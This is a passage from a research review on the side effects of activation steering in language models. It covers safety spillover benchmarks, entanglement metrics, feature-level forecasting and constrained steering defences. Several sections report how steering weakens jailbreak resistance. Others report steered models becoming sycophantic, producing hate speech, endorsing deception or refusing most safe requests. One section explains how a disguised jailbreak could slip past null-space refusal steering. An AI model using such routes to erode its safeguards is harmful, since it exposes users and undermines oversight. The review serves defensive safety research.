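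Steering can weaken a model's safeguards even when its target doesn't involve refusal. *The Rogue Scalpel* (ICLR 2026) reports that even random or harmless-looking directions can have this effect.

### Spillover between safety behaviours

Jailbreak resistance is only one of many behaviours that steering could affect. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, measured spillover with 17 datasets in seven groups, which they call perspectives: harmfulness, bias, hallucination, social behaviour, reasoning, honesty and factual accuracy, and moral and political judgement. They steered three chat models in three ways, to answer harmful requests, to hallucinate less and to show less bias, using five methods. Their measure of side effects, which they call entanglement, is the root mean square of the changes on the datasets outside the target perspective:

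$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\left(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\right)^2}$$

If scores on four datasets change by 6, −6, 0 and 0 points, the average change is zero but $E$ is about 4.2. Improvements raise $E$ as much as equally large declines do. This suits a measure of specificity, though a user may not mind a side effect that makes the model more honest.

Steering changed social behaviour and moral and political judgement most, whatever the target. The average effect on the worst-affected perspective was above 10% in Llama-3.1-8B and around 5% in the other models, while the effect on reasoning always stayed below 2%. Models steered to answer harmful requests also became more sycophantic and did more to keep users talking. Some individual social scores fell by as much as 76%.

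Other side effects were harder to predict. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma-2-2B towards left-leaning opinions and Llama-3.1-8B towards right-leaning ones. One of the methods for steering Llama and Qwen to answer harmful requests also made them less likely to distort an opinion when asked to rephrase it. Two methods for reducing the same kind of hallucination in Llama had opposite effects on another kind. A list of side effects for one model and method is therefore a poor substitute for testing the combination a developer intends to use.

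The small effect on reasoning seems to conflict with the large losses O'Brien and colleagues measured, but the strength of the intervention probably explains much of the difference. Siu and colleagues normally discarded any direction that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much. Without this filter, side effects rose in most cases and often more than doubled.

They summarise the trade-off by dividing the improvement on the target by $E$. This ratio can mislead because an improvement of 2 points with an $E$ of 0.25 scores the same as an improvement of 40 points with an $E$ of 5. One method scored above 7 for reducing bias in two models, although its effect on bias was small. A negative ratio must mean that the target moved the wrong way, because $E$ can't be negative, but they interpret it as side effects outweighing the improvement.

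### Pretrained and fine-tuned models

The same intervention can have different side effects before and after a model is fine-tuned. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a 2025 ICML workshop paper, Raedler, Li and colleagues steered pretrained and fine-tuned models away from social stereotypes. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned models.

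A summary score can hide this difference. Suppose a model completes a sentence in a stereotyped way 40% of the time, in a counter-stereotyped way 30% of the time and in an unrelated way 30% of the time. If steering cuts unrelated completions to 10% and the freed probability is split equally between the other two, stereotyped completions rise to 50%, but their share of the relevant completions falls from 57% to 56%. A researcher who looked only at that share would see a slight improvement.

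Raedler and colleagues hypothesise that fine-tuning concentrates activations in fewer directions, so that unrelated behaviours overlap more. A vector tested only on the pretrained model may behave quite differently in the fine-tuned version that most people use.

Reducing one bias can also worsen another. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) describes this as a frequent result of targeted bias reduction and attributes it to entangled concepts. Siu and colleagues also saw this in Qwen-2.5-7B, where improving the model's answers on subtle stereotypes could make it agree more with openly toxic statements.

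### Side effects compared with those of prompting

Prompts also have side effects, so it is most useful to compare methods that achieve the same amount of control. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using 500 concepts and 15 measures covering the target, fluency, abilities, safety, transfer to other languages and dependence on training data. Methods with an adjustable strength were tested at several settings.

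On both models, any activation steering method that made the model express the concept more strongly than prompting did also had larger side effects overall. On the 9B model, for example, one of the strongest methods raised the concept-expression score by 1.30 on a scale from 0 to 2, but also caused an average normalised loss of 0.12 on the other measures. Side effects generally grew with the strength of control, and methods that learned their intervention from example responses tended to offer a better trade-off than simple ones such as difference in means. Steering often worked as well with prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish as in English, but the answers became less relevant and less fluent.

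The overall result depends on how Yang and colleagues combine the measures, so a user who cares only about refusals might rank the methods differently. Steering still has the advantage that its strength is adjustable and can go beyond what their prompts achieved.

Prompting can also change properties of a text that the instructions don't mention. In an example from *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025), a model asked to change how difficult a text was to read also changed its formality. In the paper's tests, larger and newer models were better at changing the requested property by the right amount but hardly better at leaving other properties alone. The models tested are now more than a year old.

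### Predicting side effects before steering

Testing every feature in a large dictionary would take a lot of computation. Duan, whose approximation for later layers appears above, tried to use statistics computed without steering to predict which features steer cleanly. Duan took 300 features from each of four models, added each feature's direction to the last token of Wikipedia passages, and measured two properties.

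The first is stability, or how consistently the feature changes the logits across passages. Duan calculates it like Braun's directional agreement, as the average cosine between the change on each passage and the average change. A second version uses the absolute value of each cosine, so a change in exactly the opposite direction also counts as consistent. The other property is collateral spread, the number of features at a later layer that move by more than 0.05. Duan sometimes divides this number by the size of the change in the logits, because a feature with a large intended effect will disturb more of the network.

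The predictors include how close other features' directions are to the chosen feature's direction, which features tend to be active together, and how strongly the direction would affect the logits if it went straight to the output. Duan fitted a linear formula to four fifths of the features and tested it on the rest.

| Model | Rank correlation, stability | Rank correlation, collateral |
|---|---|---|
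| GPT-2-small | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.45 | 0.63 |

These correlations are moderate but useful, and they are stronger than those for predictions based only on how often or how strongly a feature is active. Crowding was the best single predictor of collateral spread in GPT-2, but the direct effect on the logits was the best in Pythia and Llama. A researcher therefore has to steer some features in each new model and dictionary to fit the formula before using it to predict the side effects of steering the others.

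Duan also tested whether the forecasts help someone choose a feature. For each model, Duan used the formula to select 25 to 32 features predicted to steer cleanly and the same number predicted to steer messily, then steered both groups on new passages. Stability here uses absolute cosines, and collateral spread is relative to the size of the effect. Asterisks mark differences that are statistically significant before any correction for the number of tests.

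| Model | Stability, clean / messy | Collateral, clean / messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.610 / 0.538* | 3.49 / 4.01* |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 / 0.803* | 0.68 / 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 / 0.214 | 0.433 / 0.450* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 / 0.212 | 0.209 / 0.281* |

Choosing features this way reduced collateral spread by about a quarter in Llama, 13% in GPT-2 and only 4% in Gemma, though the GPT-2 result is not statistically significant after the strictest correction. In the two larger models, even features the formula predicted to be clean had a stability of about 0.2, so their effect on the logits varied greatly between passages. When Duan switched to a Llama dictionary with four times as many features, the forecasts still worked, but the benefit from selecting features became less stable.

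Low collateral spread also isn't the same as high specificity, because Duan's count would include changes that should follow from the edit. When a user changes France to China, for example, later features for language and continent should change too. The count doesn't measure whether the steered model loses abilities or becomes easier to jailbreak.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) predicts changes in behaviours instead of features. How much a behaviour changed depended largely on the behaviour itself, whatever the steering vector was for. Whether it increased or decreased depended on both the steered behaviour and the affected one. Siu and colleagues similarly found that social behaviour was fragile under every kind of steering, but that the direction of its change was hard to predict. A developer could use such forecasts to test the most fragile behaviours first.

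Forecasts and benchmarks both require choosing in advance what to measure. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes an automatic search that proposes differences between the altered model's answers and the original's, then tests each one. On personality questions written by Anthropic, it confirmed 41 differences on average. In one case, the altered model began to produce promotional content and occasional hate speech, and became more likely to treat deception as a means to an end. Scores based on a single answer token barely reflected these changes.

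### Vectors that spare other behaviour

To limit side effects, Siu and colleagues also tested conditional steering, as in CAST, which steers only when a detector triggers it. For harmfulness, it was as effective as unfiltered steering in all three models, and its side effects were close to those of filtered steering. It did poorly for bias, probably because the questions about bias resembled the ordinary instructions they had used to set the detector's threshold, so steering switched on too often. Even with a detector, steering Llama against one kind of hallucination partly jailbroke it and made it more openly biased.

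*AlphaSteer* (2025) builds the condition into the steering operation. Instead of adding a fixed vector, it adds a push that depends on the activation:

$$h' = h + a\,\Delta h, \qquad \text{with} \quad \Delta H_b = 0$$

$\Delta$ is a matrix learned to produce refusals, and the columns of $H_b$ are activations from a sample of harmless prompts. The condition requires the push to be zero on all of them. Suppose harmless prompts vary only in the first number of the activation, while plainly harmful ones also have a large second number. The method can then use a $\Delta$ whose push depends only on the second number. A harmless activation of $(3, 0)$ is unchanged, and a harmful one of $(3, 2)$ is pushed in proportion to its second number, 2.

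In practice, steering still affects harmless prompts slightly. *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same constraint to models that also take images. The constraint protects harmless prompts better than a fixed vector does, but it may be weak against well-disguised attacks. If a jailbreak moves a harmful request from $(3, 2)$ to $(3, 0.1)$, the push towards refusal shrinks to a twentieth of its size. Whether this happens depends on how closely real jailbreaks resemble harmless prompts in the directions that $\Delta$ uses.

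Other methods change the vector itself. In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) used an SAE to measure how a vector affects all the features, then looked for a vector that raises one chosen feature while changing the others little. They report a better balance between steering and coherence than with ordinary contrastive vectors or a feature's own direction. This method measures side effects later in the network as well as overlap at one layer, but it can only protect concepts that the SAE's dictionary contains.

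Many steering operations treat a change in any direction as equally disruptive. COAST, the method in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026), uses ordinary activations to estimate which directions are most disruptive to change, then looks for a change that achieves the steering goal with the least total disruption. The paper reports a better trade-off between steering and unrelated abilities. A change that causes little disruption on ordinary activations may still weaken safeguards against unusual inputs.

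*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) addresses safeguards directly by training the vector to meet three requirements. The vector must keep its original effect on relevant prompts, must not make refusals less likely on harmful prompts, and must not make them more likely on harmless ones. For refusals, the training compares the steered and unsteered models only on tokens that indicate a refusal, so the vector can still change other words. Without the third requirement, a vector could meet the second by making the model refuse everything. O'Brien and colleagues saw a similar problem at their strongest setting, where the model refused 68% of safe requests.

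A developer could add jailbreaks to the training prompts for any of these methods. Goyal and Daumé consider this a natural remedy but warn that it may not protect against new attacks. A fair test would therefore use types of jailbreak that were left out of training entirely, since testing on new examples of a type used in training would overstate the protection.

Like safety audits, any such test also needs control directions. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses three kinds of control vectors, which are vectors of the same length as the steering vector, vectors computed from shuffled labels, and vectors that disturb unrelated predictions by the same amount as the steering vector. The last control is particularly useful for judging specificity. If a politeness vector and a meaningless vector change unrelated predictions equally but only the politeness vector makes the text more polite, general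 disturbance can't explain the added politeness.

### Audits of causally grounded concepts

None of these audits tests a concept that has been proven identifiable. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods, from averages to networks that generate a vector from a description, but no identifiability theorem supports any of them or the methods tested by Siu and colleagues and by Goyal and Daumé. It is therefore unknown whether steering with causally grounded concepts would better preserve abilities or resistance to jailbreaks.

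The closest evidence comes from Mueller and colleagues, who found that sparse shift autoencoders, despite their guarantee, were less selective than Top-K SAEs, but they did not test abilities or safeguards. For images, Kong and colleagues partly checked specificity by testing ordinary prompts and other artists' styles.

A vector that contains only one concept may have fewer side effects, because it would avoid those caused by mixing two concepts at the same layer. But later layers can combine concepts that were separate earlier. The theorems also assume particular data distributions, and a jailbreak may well violate those assumptions. Even a perfectly isolated concept of "harmless-looking request" would apply to a well-disguised harmful request.

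The experiment would not be difficult to set up. A researcher could compute a direction for needless refusal with a sparse shift autoencoder, choose a steering strength that gives the same improvement as difference in means, and run Goyal and Daumé's tests. If the loss under jailbreaks were clearly smaller than the 15 to 28 points they reported, the theoretical guarantee would have a measurable practical benefit.
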